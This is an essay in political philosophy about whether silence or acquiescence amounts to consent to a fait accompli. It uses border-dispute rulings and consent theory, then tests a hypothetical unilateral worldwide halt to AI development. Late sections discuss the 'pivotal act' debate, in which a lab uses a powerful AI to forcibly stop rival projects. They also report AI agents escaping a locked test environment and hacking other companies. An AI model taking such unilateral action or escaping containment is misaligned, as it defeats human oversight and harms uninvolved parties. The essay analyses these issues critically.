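A protest can preserve a claim for decades without making the other side leave. The ICJ's *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025) shows this in a dispute over a land boundary that France and Spain fixed by treaty in 1900, when they ruled the two countries. Near the Utamboni River, Spain went on to govern towns on the French side of the line, where it took censuses, ran schools and courts, and enforced criminal law. Equatorial Guinea argued that France and Spain had accepted a different boundary through this conduct.

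The Court rejected this argument because France had protested against Spanish incursions several times and had kept relying on the treaty line. Internal French documents also showed that France did not approve of the change. In 1953, for example, its national mapping institute called the Spanish presence a flagrant violation of the treaty. The protests did not remove Spain from the towns, but they helped preserve the boundary that Gabon later inherited from France.

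The same judgment shows the effect of a lack of protest in the two countries' dispute over three tiny islands. Nobody has ever lived permanently on the islands and no treaty gave them to either side, so the Court asked whether Spain had displayed continuous and uncontested authority over them. Spain had done so, and France did not protest. After Gabon became independent in 1960, it signed an agreement that required Spain's permission for any work on one of the islands. In 1970 newly independent Equatorial Guinea declared the islands part of its territory, and the United Nations sent the decree to every member state. The Court had no evidence that Gabon objected.

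Gabon's later fait accompli did not give it title to the three islands it disputed with Equatorial Guinea. According to allAfrica's *Equatorial Guinea Wins Rights to Disputed Islands From Gabon*, Gabonese troops drove Equatorial Guinea's soldiers off the largest island in 1972, and Gabon has controlled all three since then. In court, Gabon relied on a document that it said the two presidents had signed in 1974. The ICJ found that this was not a binding treaty, partly because neither government had mentioned it in their negotiations between 1979 and 2003. Gabon also did not mention the document when it claimed the islands in a 1999 protest against a new decree. The Court held, by thirteen votes to two, that the title with the force of law was the one Equatorial Guinea had inherited from Spain in 1968.

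### Governments, their people and the value of a protest

In all these cases, the judges considered whether governments had stayed silent. Siam was an absolute monarchy in 1908, and the majority asked only what its ministers, governors and commissioners had known and done. Gabon inherited the consequences of what France had said and failed to say long before independence, when few Gabonese could influence French policy. Judge Yusuf, who voted with the majority in 2025, objected to the Court's continued use of colonial doctrines, including the idea that a colonial power could gain title by displaying authority in an occupied African territory. His objection suggests a further one, that France's failure to protest to Spain was one colonial government's silence towards another and is not evidence of what Africans accepted.

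A government's silence can therefore bind a state without showing that its people consented. This may be reasonable where the claim belongs to the state, such as a claim to a strip of border, and citizens have authorised the government to handle such claims. It is less reasonable where the complaint belongs to individuals. A farmer whose field ends up in another country because a minister failed to check a map may have to accept the new frontier, but he has not agreed to lose his field. The minister could not give up the farmer's complaint unless the farmer had authorised him to.

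The majority in the Preah Vihear case also gave a reason that has little to do with consent. Countries establish frontiers to be stable and final, and no frontier would be stable if either side could reopen it whenever somebody found a mistake. This is a good reason to make states object promptly, and it would apply even if everyone knew that Siam had never accepted the map. Similar reasoning supports prescription, the acquisition of a right through long, undisturbed possession.

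Whether a powerless party can dissent by protesting depends on what the protest can achieve. Spain stayed in the Utamboni towns despite French protests, so France could not refuse the occupation by protesting, but the protests did help it keep its claim. If a state knows that protesting would preserve its claim and can protest safely, it gives up the claim by staying silent. Huemer's condition is then satisfied for the claim, though not for the occupation, because the state knows that a protest would have prevented the loss of its claim.

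States have this option because other institutions treat their protests as significant. Foreign ministries keep diplomatic notes, and judges may read them a century later. Somebody who writes to a newspaper to object to a fait accompli usually has no such assurance. Unless some institution must take her objection into account, it preserves nothing that she would have lost by staying silent. Siam had a treaty with France and had asked for the maps, but she may have no connection with the people who acted, and so no duty to object. If she had no duty and objecting was dangerous, neither of the maxim's conditions is met, and her silence does not give up even her complaint about the original act.

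## Whether benefits, time or a duty to agree can replace consent

People have many duties that they never agreed to, such as the duty not to steal. So people affected by a fait accompli might have to put up with it even though they never consented and gave up nothing by keeping quiet. This might be because they benefited from it, because it has lasted so long that overturning it would now be wrong, or because they had a duty to agree to it in the first place. Philosophers have used all these ideas to explain how governments could have authority without consent. Benefits, time or a duty to agree could replace consent to a fait accompli only if they removed the complaint about the original act, permitted the actor to keep enforcing the result, or obliged people not to undo it.

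### Benefits nobody asked for

According to the principle of fair play, people who take the benefits of a joint effort should do their share of the work. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who first stated the principle concisely, held that people who run an enterprise together and limit their own freedom by following its rules have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. Simmons compares this with a fuller version that Rawls published in 1964, in which the scheme must be just and mutually beneficial and binds only people who have accepted its benefits.

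Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who rejected the principle, imagined that your neighbours find a public address system and use it to entertain the neighbourhood. They post a list that assigns each of the 365 adults, including you, one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window to listen, and you have chuckled at a few of the stories. Your turn comes after 138 days. Nozick thinks you may refuse it, because you might have preferred no entertainment to working for a day to get a year of it. In his view, people can't simply give others benefits and then demand something in return.

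Simmons replies that Nozick has overlooked the difference between receiving a benefit and accepting it. Suppose a mad doctor kidnaps Simmons and injects him with an experimental drug that turns out to make him much stronger and more intelligent. Simmons has benefited without accepting anything. Similarly, a stranger who mows my lawn while I am away gives me the same benefit as one who asks me first, but I have accepted it only from the one who asked.

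For Simmons, a person accepts a benefit if he tries to get it and succeeds, or if he takes it willingly and knowingly. In his example, Jones's neighbours vote to dig a well because the local water is polluted. Jones angrily refuses to have anything to do with it, but once the well is dug, he takes water home from it every night. Simmons thinks Jones now owes his share of the costs, even if he shouts while drawing the water that he will never join their stupid scheme. Jones hasn't consented, so his obligation must come from taking the water. He owes it to the neighbours who paid for the well and maintain it, whereas a person who consents is bound to whomever he made the agreement with.

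Jones could easily have stayed away from the well. Simmons calls such benefits "readily available" and contrasts them with "open" benefits, which people can't avoid without considerable inconvenience. Most benefits that governments provide are open, since someone who doesn't want the army's protection or pollution control would have to emigrate to avoid them. The benefits of a fait accompli may be even harder to avoid, since the kidnapped patient can't escape the drug by moving elsewhere.

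Simmons thinks people can accept even an open benefit, although they usually don't. They must know that it comes from a cooperative scheme, think it worth what they have to contribute, and not regard it as forced on them. He describes a tenant called Willie who enjoys living in a tidy neighbourhood but would rather live in an ugly one than spend his weekends gardening. Simmons concludes that Willie owes nothing, although many of us would call him a free rider. He compares Willie to a salesman who works in the same streets all day and enjoys them just as much, but whom nobody would expect to do any gardening.

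This makes the acceptance of an open benefit depend largely on a person's attitude. Suppose the doctor injects two patients, and one is delighted with the result while the other is horrified. Neither can reverse it. If the doctor's assistants then ask for help with the laboratory's rent, it would be strange if the first patient had to pay because he likes being clever. He endorsed the injection afterwards, but he couldn't have turned down the benefit. Even if he uses his new intelligence to win a chess tournament, he couldn't have chosen to play without it. I therefore doubt that welcoming or using a benefit he cannot decline puts anyone under an obligation. If the doctor offered a monthly booster and the patient kept coming back for it, he might owe something for the boosters, provided that he could safely do without them.

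The principle also applies only where people have cooperated. Simmons argues that people with no common plan and no awareness of working together are not in a cooperative scheme. He doubts that most citizens see obeying the law as their part in a joint venture, and thinks many feel that they buy the benefits of government with their taxes. Someone who carries out a fait accompli alone has a weaker claim under the principle than a government does, because nobody else took part. People who then leave the result in place out of fear or habit aren't making sacrifices for one another.

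This could change if the people affected later ran the new arrangement together. Those who accepted its benefits could then have a duty to do their part, which might include not undoing it, and Hart allows that the rules of such an enterprise may authorise officials to enforce them. The original wrong would not necessarily prevent such a duty. Simmons rejects Rawls's condition that the scheme must be just, though he thinks that serious injustice can outweigh a duty to cooperate. But those who had borne the burdens would hold the right to other people's restraint, and the original actor might not be one of them. Fair play would not remove the complaint about what he did either, just as the patient who accepts a booster every month can still want the doctor prosecuted for kidnapping him.

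### Possession and the needs of society

Hume rejected consent as the usual basis of government but still thought subjects had a duty to obey. In paragraph 35 of his essay, he says that people's first instincts lead them either to do as they please or to seek power over others. They learn from experience that society can't survive without magistrates, and that magistrates can't do their work unless people obey them. For Hume, the duty to obey comes from this general interest in preserving society.

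Hume argues in the next two paragraphs that promises add nothing to this explanation. If people must obey because they tacitly promised to, somebody can still ask why they must keep their promises. They must because people could not trade or deal with each other safely if nobody kept his word. So the duty to keep promises also depends on what society needs, and we could have explained the duty to obey that way from the start.

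This shows at most that people should obey some government, but a usurper needs to show that they should obey his. Hume admits in paragraph 38 that it is often very hard to say who the lawful sovereign is. The easiest case is a ruler whose ancestors have governed in a direct line for ages, even though historians usually find that the family's rule began with usurpation and violence. Hume thinks the same is true of every house and field if we trace its ownership back, and that society could not function if people insisted on such inquiries. In paragraph 45, he adds that when an absolute monarchy has no legal heir, the throne may safely go to whoever occupies it first. He thinks present possession counts for more in government than in private property because revolutions cause so much disorder.

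Time helps the possessor partly by changing what people believe. The subjects in paragraph 22, for example, come to regard a usurper's family as their lawful rulers. But Hume doesn't think a fixed number of years is enough. In paragraph 31 he recalls that the house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years while its rivals' supporters seemed to multiply daily. He also faults the supporters of the exiled Stuarts for backing a family that he thinks the nation justly expelled, not merely for staying loyal so long.

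Locke also connects acquiescence with time. In §110 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he describes early families who grew up under a father's authority and then under his eldest son's. People found this rule mild and fair, and they acquiesced in it for generations, until the family seemed to have gained a right of succession by prescription. The rest of the chapter makes this passage less useful to a usurper. Locke says that such monarchies were commonly elective near their beginnings, and that American peoples who preferred a dead king's heir would still pass him over if they found him weak. Early rulers held their power in trust for the public good. When later princes abused it, people examined the origin and rights of government more carefully and looked for ways to restrain their rulers.

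The people in Locke's §110 acquiesced in something they could have refused, and time at most confirmed their choice. The conquered peoples of §192 never had that choice, which is why Locke lets their descendants throw off the conqueror's government. Hume's argument doesn't depend on whether subjects could have refused. Subjects who grumble every day have as much reason to preserve public order as those who say nothing, so we can't infer from their obedience whether they consented.

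Hume's argument can justify a duty not to overturn a settled result, and some permission for whoever is in power to prevent people from overturning it. It doesn't make the original seizure innocent. It also applies only when undoing the result would cause disorder. If a neighbour fences off part of my garden and I can take the fence down without a fight, keeping order doesn't require me to leave it there.

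This view also rewards a usurper for making himself hard to remove. If he puts his own men in every office and burns the old records, removing him will cause more disorder, so his subjects will have a stronger reason to leave him alone. Hume could reply that they should still consider the disorder, whoever caused it. A family deciding whether to risk a civil war should do so, but the disorder is an odd basis for the usurper's claim to the throne.

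### Changed circumstances

Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, argues that changed circumstances can supersede an injustice, regardless of how many years have passed. He imagines several groups living on a plain where each has its own waterhole and there is enough water for everyone. Out of greed, one group forces its way into another's waterhole and refuses to share its own in return. This is unjust, and the intruders should leave. Then all the other waterholes nearby dry up. The intruders now need the water, and Waldron thinks justice requires the owners to share it, so an arrangement that was unjust when it began is no longer unjust.

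In a harder version, the intruders could have reached another waterhole if they had stayed at home, but their invasion has left them stranded too far away, so their need is partly the result of their own wrongdoing. Waldron still thinks the owners must share, at least until the intruders can move, because the intruders' infant children have done nothing wrong and many would die on the journey. An injustice can therefore create circumstances that later help make its result acceptable.

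Waldron developed the argument with his own country, New Zealand, in mind. The British acquired 34 million acres of the South Island from the Ngai Tahu, a Maori tribe, for just over £14,750, and left them 35,000 acres. An official tribunal later found that the British had acted unconscionably. Waldron doesn't dispute that there were injustices, and he thinks apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due. But he finds it incredible that justice would now require anything like the original distribution of land, because New Zealand has about twenty times as many people as in 1840, most of them in cities, and the settlers' descendants can't all go to Europe.

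An obvious objection is that this encourages people to commit injustices and hold on until circumstances change. Waldron considers it in connection with Israeli settlements in the Occupied Territories, which he regards as unjust and which some settlers hope will become legitimate in time. He answers that his argument doesn't excuse an ongoing injustice, which people should stop, or reverse at once if it has just happened. The prospect that the injustice will later be superseded may even make it worse by adding to the victims' despair. But once circumstances have changed, Waldron thinks we must do what justice then requires, even if refusing would discourage future wrongdoers. He likens such a refusal to hanging an innocent man to deter worse crimes.

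Waldron is right that we shouldn't let children die of thirst to deter future invaders. His advice to stop or reverse the injustice at once is less helpful in a fait accompli, because people learn of it too late to stop it and can't easily reverse it. His argument does favour whoever makes reversal hardest, to the extent that such an actor is more likely to still be in place when circumstances change.

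The intruders' reward is limited, though. They get enough water to live on, but they don't become owners of the waterhole or gain the right to decide how everyone uses it. Waldron thinks the groups should ration the water according to everybody's needs. If the old waterholes filled up again, the intruders would presumably have to go home. They may also be liable for the original invasion, which Waldron treats as a separate question.

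Changed circumstances can therefore oblige people not to undo a result, and can permit others to protect it, for as long as those circumstances last, but the complaint about the original act still stands. Neither effect has anything to do with consent. Owners who had protested for a century would still have to share their water in a drought, and if the drought never came, the intruders would have to leave even if the owners had never objected.

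### Refusals that don't count

Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, defends an idea closer to consent, which he calls normative consent. Philosophers generally agree that consent can be void, for example when someone gives it under duress. Estlund thinks a refusal can be void too. If it would be wrong for me to refuse consent to someone's authority, my refusal has no effect, and I have the same duties as if I had agreed.

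Frank, in *Against Normative Consent*, discusses one of Estlund's examples, an emergency on a plane. Joe ought to promise to obey the flight attendant, because otherwise he may hinder the rescue of many people. Estlund thinks Joe must obey her even if he wrongly refuses to promise. Estlund defends democratic authority similarly. Citizens have a duty to commit themselves to a fair system of law, much as they should accept jury verdicts instead of taking revenge themselves, so the law binds them even if they haven't made that commitment.

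Appealing to a duty to agree would be convenient for someone defending a fait accompli. He wouldn't have to show that anybody's silence meant consent, or that anybody had a safe way to object. He could even admit that everyone had refused. But he would have to show that refusing was wrong, which people who object to what he did will usually deny.

Even when it is wrong to refuse, the refusal is often still binding. Suppose I borrowed my neighbour's ladder last week and now refuse to lend him mine. I am behaving badly, but he still shouldn't take it from my shed. This is clearest when the refusal concerns a person's own body. Estlund accepts that a basically sane person can forbid someone to have sex with her by refusing, whatever her reasons. He doubts that state coercion works the same way, though he won't call the idea ridiculous.

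A defender of normative consent could say that interference with our bodies and property is worse than a duty we didn't choose. Joe might then still have a duty to obey the flight attendant despite his refusal, but his refusal could be a reason for her not to tie him to his seat. The distinction is plausible, but it makes normative consent more useful for establishing a duty not to undo a result than for permitting anyone to enforce it. If the flight attendant may tie Joe down, the danger he poses to the other passengers seems a better explanation than an agreement he ought to have made.

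Frank's main objection is that a duty to consent either adds nothing or leaves people with a choice. I already have a duty not to kill you for pleasure, so it would be silly to say that I must also consent to an arrangement that forbids it. But suppose I have agreed to lend each of my neighbours a garden tool once a month. This may require me to consent to something, but not to lending Judy my hedge trimmer on Saturday morning, because I could lend her a rake on Sunday. Frank thinks the same dilemma applies to political authority. If citizens already have a duty to obey the law, that duty doesn't come from a duty to consent. If they only have a more general duty, such as promoting justice, they can probably fulfil it without agreeing to obey this particular government.

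Joe has only one flight attendant nearby and no time to consider alternatives. This emergency is enough to explain why he should do as she says, without mentioning a promise, so the dilemma seems to apply to his case too. Estlund could answer that the emergency explains why Joe should agree, and that his duty to agree explains why he must obey. Frank has not shown that this is impossible, but it is hard to see what the duty to agree adds. Either way, Joe hasn't consented, because consent lets a person decide whether another will have a right over him, and Joe's decision makes no difference. Edmundson (2011) argues more generally that theories of this kind share too few of the virtues of consent to establish political obligation.

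Frank's point about choice makes a fait accompli especially hard to justify. Suppose a stranger takes my car to drive an injured child to hospital. If I had been there, I might have had a duty to let him use it. That duty would have existed before he took the car, so unlike fair play or the passage of time, it could remove my complaint about the original act. But if I could have driven the child myself, or a doctor lived next door, the stranger can't say that my duty to help was a duty to agree to his way of helping. Someone who acts first and announces it afterwards deprives others of the chance to choose another way, so he would have to show that no other acceptable way existed.

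Estlund admits that he has offered little positive argument for several important steps in his theory. He defends this as a reasonable way to explore an idea, noting that Darwin's theory was promising long before anyone had good evidence of how parents pass on their traits. That is a fair defence of a philosophical project, but it would offer little reassurance to someone whose refusal had been declared void, especially if what she refused could not be undone.

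A duty to agree may also end. Estlund thinks even unanimous consent is not enough to justify a lasting policy, because people may reasonably change their minds, and he sees no reason to hold middle-aged citizens to a justification they accepted at college. A duty to agree that depends on an emergency should be at least as open to change. Joe may have to obey the flight attendant until everyone is off the plane, but he can refuse if she is still giving him orders in the terminal.

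## A completed worldwide halt to AI development

Writers on AI risk have argued for acts like the worldwide halt on the grounds that everyone may die without them, which resembles Joe's emergency on the plane. They don't claim that people would consent to such an act by putting up with it. An actor would need that argument only afterwards, to answer complaints about the halt and to claim a right to keep it in place.

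### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and from the researchers around him. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes curing cancer, because that wouldn't change the danger from AI. It includes preventing any hostile superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) from arising, "in the nice case, only temporarily".

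The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace comes up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. A permanent worldwide halt would be a joker that keeps every ace in the deck. It would matter enormously, but it would not necessarily be good, since it would hold back the red aces too. Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to halt it permanently. A temporary halt would at least let people revisit the decision later.

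Yudkowsky gives his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, which Critch (2022) quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people can. Yudkowsky argues that one careful company can't make the world safe, because a careless one will build something dangerous a few months later. Stopping everyone else takes a great deal of power, he argues, and an AI system too weak to be dangerous couldn't do it. He sums this up as "There are no pivotal weak acts." His argument doesn't depend on whether anyone consents.

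Andrew Critch, another researcher on AI risk, had already argued against such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). Dozens of people had told him that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build it safely allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. They concluded that the first group should use its system to shut the others down by force. Critch accepts both premises, except that he would write "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". He rejects the conclusion because the group doesn't have to do everything itself. It could show influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger what its systems can do, and they could then help bring in regulation.

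He also thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Rival companies that heard of it would fear for their property and even their safety, and would race to get there first. The group would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, who might come to distrust one another as well. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it quickly. Critch wants humanity to have some means of shutting down a runaway system in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it. He titles this part "It Matters Who Does Things", and the same principle explains why only someone with standing, such as the chairman, can put a new meeting time to the board.

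In his later post, Critch keeps the goal but no longer relies on a single actor to achieve it. Several states and companies could each bring in part of the change over time, in what he calls a pivotal process. He doesn't predict that they will succeed, but he thinks trying this way is safer because nobody would have reason to fear that one laboratory was about to remake the world.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments by asking who would control the result, what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and whether the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He added that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening than his own until Critch made it less vague. His questions bear on consent as well as safety, because a pivotal process obtains consent only from those who join it. If fifty governments join and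 then enforce the process on one that refused, that government is no better off than it would be under a single actor.

Critch originally wrote "legitimate global regulatory efforts". A reader objected that calling something illegitimate can mean several different things. Said of a COVID test someone developed in 2020, it could mean that the test didn't work, that the regulator hadn't approved it, or that her employer wouldn't let her build it. Critch agreed and changed the phrase to "global regulatory efforts from a broader base of consensual actors". This is an improvement, because consent is easier to check than legitimacy. But the actors in his examples are states and companies, and he doesn't discuss how their consent relates to that of the people who live under them.

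Another reader replied that people favour a unilateral act only because they have given up on persuading bodies such as the United Nations, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." To justify a halt by a duty to agree instead of by consent, whoever acted first would have to show that there was no acceptable alternative. Critch thinks there are many workable ways to regulate AI, and a third reader asked why the leading project couldn't protect people by making society more resilient. If either approach would work, people had no duty to agree to a halt. If Yudkowsky is right, the halt may be justified as an emergency measure, but that would not mean anyone had consented to it.

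### Four versions of the halt

Whether people could consent to a halt depends heavily on how it came about. In one version, the actor tells nobody beforehand and makes the halt irreversible. People find out when development stops everywhere, and they may never learn who stopped it. In another version, the actor explains what it has done, publishes an address for objections and reads them for a year. It punishes nobody for objecting, but it leaves the halt in place.

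A reversible halt would leave more options open. The actor would stop development but keep a way to restart it, protect its critics, and commit itself to a binding worldwide vote after three years. Governments might instead negotiate and ratify a treaty against AI development before enforcing a ban.

| Condition | Secret and final | Announced, objections without effect | Reversible, with a binding vote | Treaty beforehand |
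|---|---|---|---|---|
| People know what happened and who did it | Only afterwards, and perhaps never who | Yes, but only afterwards | Yes, but only afterwards | Yes, in advance |
| Someone entitled to ask puts a question to them | No | No, they get only an announcement | Yes, if they accept the body that runs the vote | Yes, for governments |
| They have time and a known way to answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for governments |
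| Saying no is easy and safe | Perhaps, but there may be nobody to say it to | Yes | Yes | Usually, unless a stronger state threatens them |
| Saying no can change the outcome | No | No | Yes, at the vote | Yes, a government can stay out |
| They can leave the arrangement | No | No | Only if the vote ends it | Only if members let others stay out or withdraw |
| Supporters and opponents act differently | Hardly at all | Only in what they say | Yes, when they vote | Yes, when they sign or refuse |
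| What could count as consent | Nothing people do by keeping quiet | At most, silence that gives up a complaint | A vote to keep the halt | Signature and ratification |

The secret version of the halt fails almost all the conditions for tacit consent. It may satisfy the condition about safety, since an actor who has made the halt irreversible has no need to punish people for complaining. But consent gives a right to somebody, and people who don't know who stopped AI development, or whether anyone did, have nobody to give that right to. Even Hume's usurper avoids this defect, because his subjects know who rules them.

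The actor has a better formal case for consent if it announces the halt, because it could then claim to have met each of Simmons's five conditions, as the chairman could after selling the warehouse. But everyone knows that objecting won't restart development, so silence can't be permission for the halt. Silence could still give up a claim to compensation. If an independent court offered compensation and warned that people who filed no claim within two years would lose it, a person who heard of this, understood it and let the deadline pass would arguably have given up her claim. The actor could not set such a deadline for its own victims, however, and billions of people would probably never hear of it.

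With the reversible version, much depends on which outcome the organisers make the default. The halt could end unless a majority votes to keep it, which would require people's active support. If it instead continues unless a majority votes to lift it, everyone who doesn't vote helps to keep it in place, and the actor is relying on silence again. The gap between the Swedish and Dutch donor registers suggests how much difference the default could make. Someone other than the actor must also be able to restart development, because otherwise the actor could ignore a result it disliked.

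Even a well-run vote can't make it true that the actor had permission at the start. People who vote to keep the halt permit it from then on, and they may also drop their complaint about the first three years. People who vote against the halt have not consented at all. Locke would say that the majority binds them only if they had earlier agreed to be bound by majorities, and humanity has never agreed to that for worldwide referendums. A defender of the vote would have to argue that the minority should comply because the procedure was fair, not because they consented.

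A treaty avoids the problem of timing, since governments can refuse before the halt begins. The halt isn't a fait accompli for governments that sign, but it is for any government that refuses if the members enforce the ban on its territory anyway. Yudkowsky asked Critch about this second case.

The vote and the treaty come closest to consent, and both rely on people or governments explicitly agreeing. Their failure to resist afterwards adds nothing to that agreement and can't make up for a refusal.

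### What people have asked for

Nobody has held a vote like this, but pollsters have asked Americans some related questions. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but a majority of each party thought the pace was too fast. About eight in ten adults also thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

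The 64 percent would give an actor who had stopped AI development only weak evidence of worldwide consent. Another poll that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Americans are also only about 4 percent of the world's population.

The closest thing to a public request for a halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. More than 71,000 people have signed it, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". In the institute's own polling, 64 percent agreed with this position and 5 percent favored carrying on as now. The prohibition would be temporary, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, indicated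 in his title *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

The proposal requires public support for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. One can defend this difference by arguing that building a superintelligence would change everyone's life, so the people who want to build it should have to ask first. That argument is reasonable for a law that a legislature passes in the ordinary way and can repeal. It doesn't justify an actor making a halt final, because the public could later become entirely convinced that superintelligence was safe and still be unable to have it.

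Employees of the AI companies have asked for less than a halt. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, 1,171 of them asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. They want governments involved because, they say, every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories are asking for the option to slow down and gain time, and a halt presented as a fait accompli would take that choice away.

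Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely.

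In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside his own company. The most prominent executive campaigning for a slowdown was therefore still asking Congress for a law, and the law he wanted would not impose a permanent halt.

### Who would be consenting

"Humanity" includes people in very different positions. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and that his chief worry was the loss of jobs, including his own. If a halt saved his job, he might be delighted, but like the glad passenger, he could feel that way without having given anyone the right to impose it.

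The people who signed the statement on superintelligence asked for a prohibition in advance, which seems to go further than acquiescing afterwards, but signing a petition for a law is asking lawmakers to pass it. If I ask the council to remove a dangerous tree outside my house, I haven't given a stranger permission to fell it overnight. The signatories also asked for a ban that could end, so a permanent halt would not be what they wanted, even if they preferred it to no ban.

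Some of the people who would lose from the halt would know it at once, such as researchers who lost their work and investors who lost their money. They would have the most reason to resist, and the actor would have to restrain them for the halt to last. If they stayed quiet, the enforcement would be enough to explain their silence.

Other people would lose far more without noticing. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a permanent halt would lead to the death of somebody who is healthy today and will fall ill in eight years with a disease that AI would have cured. She has raised no objection, but she doesn't know what she will lose, so she can't have accepted the loss by staying silent. Her complaint is less clear. Nobody owes it to her to invent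 a cure, so she would have to object that someone forcibly stopped people who were willing to look for one.

Governments are better informed and have long experience of protesting. Their silence can therefore count as consent, but only if the situation called for a protest and they were able to make one. An actor that had just stopped AI development in every country, including in military laboratories, would frighten many governments too much for them to protest. A government's silence also could not waive its citizens' own complaints.

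A government's statements before the halt would also be a poor guide to its view of the halt. President Trump, for example, has resisted slowing AI development because he worries that China would gain an advantage. That objection wouldn't apply to a worldwide halt, which would stop China too, though he might have others.

Children can't consent to the halt, and Locke would deny that their parents can consent for them. Parents do make lasting decisions for a young child, such as where she grows up and what language she speaks, because someone has to and she can't. But no one has to decide during her childhood what she may build as an adult. When she turns eighteen, the halt will already be in place, and like the subjects Hume describes, who were born under a king, she may never think of it as depending on her consent. Unless someone asks her then, her silence will be no more a sign of consent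 than her parents' silence was.

People who don't yet exist can't have acquiesced in the halt. An actor could argue that it has their hypothetical consent because they would have agreed, especially if the halt prevented a catastrophe that would have stopped them from being born. They might owe their lives to the actor without owing it obedience, as a drowning man might with a ship's master who rescues him. After about 120 years, everyone who was alive at the time of the halt would be dead. Even if their failure to resist had been consent, Locke thought that people's consent could not bind their descendants.

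### The best case for consent

Someone could still make a respectable case that humanity had accepted a halt. For example, the actor might interfere with nothing else, so newspapers print what they like, parliaments debate the halt, and people march against it safely. Ten years later, surveys in every country might find that four in five people are glad of the halt, and the marches might have dwindled. People would know what happened and have had years to think about it, and any of them could safely condemn it. It seems obtuse to say they would merely be failing to resist.

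These people have given much better evidence of approval than the usurper's subjects did. Most of it comes from the surveys, though, because opponents may stay away from safe marches if they think marching is useless. The defender also needs to explain how approval became permission.

People have lived with the halt and kept its one rule for ten years, but this is little evidence that they consent to it, because most of them never meant to build an advanced AI system. They obey the rule as most of us obey a ban on keeping lions, and they would behave the same way if they hated the halt or had never heard of it. Only a few thousand people have the skills and resources to break the rule, and the actor prevents them from doing so.

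He might point instead to the freedom to protest. That freedom does allow people to consent, since a woman who can safely condemn the actor can also write that she holds nothing against it. If she writes this knowingly, she has probably given up her own complaint. But a neighbour who wrote nothing has not given up a complaint merely by having the same freedom.

The marchers also can't get the halt lifted. A government that ignores large protests may lose the next election, but this actor doesn't face elections. It could easily change that by offering a binding vote, and it would risk little by doing so if four people in five are really glad of the halt. If it refuses, it must either doubt the surveys or think that the decision shouldn't depend on what people want, and in the second case it can't justify the halt by appealing to their consent.

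### The same test for AI developers

People who would welcome a halt can answer that AI developers never asked for anyone's consent either. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* complains that companies are pursuing a dangerous technology without "broad public consent". Dupré's *Steves Unite* quotes a blunter version: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

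The charge is largely fair. Someone who uses a chatbot has agreed to the company's terms of service, but has no more agreed to the development of superintelligence than a traveller on Locke's highway has agreed to be a subject. People who never use a chatbot face the same dangers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, which had no chance to refuse.

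According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who reads this can decline to invest, but her neighbour, whose life is exposed to the same risk, has no such choice.

Tacit consent also requires knowledge of the risk. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People who didn't know about the warnings could not have accepted the risk by saying nothing.

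The developers do better than the secret halt on two conditions, because they haven't finished and objections can still have an effect. Legislatures can restrict what companies build, and some American states have begun to. People's silence about AI development would therefore be better evidence of acceptance than their silence about a completed halt. But the developers can't appeal to silence, because most Americans say the companies are going too fast.

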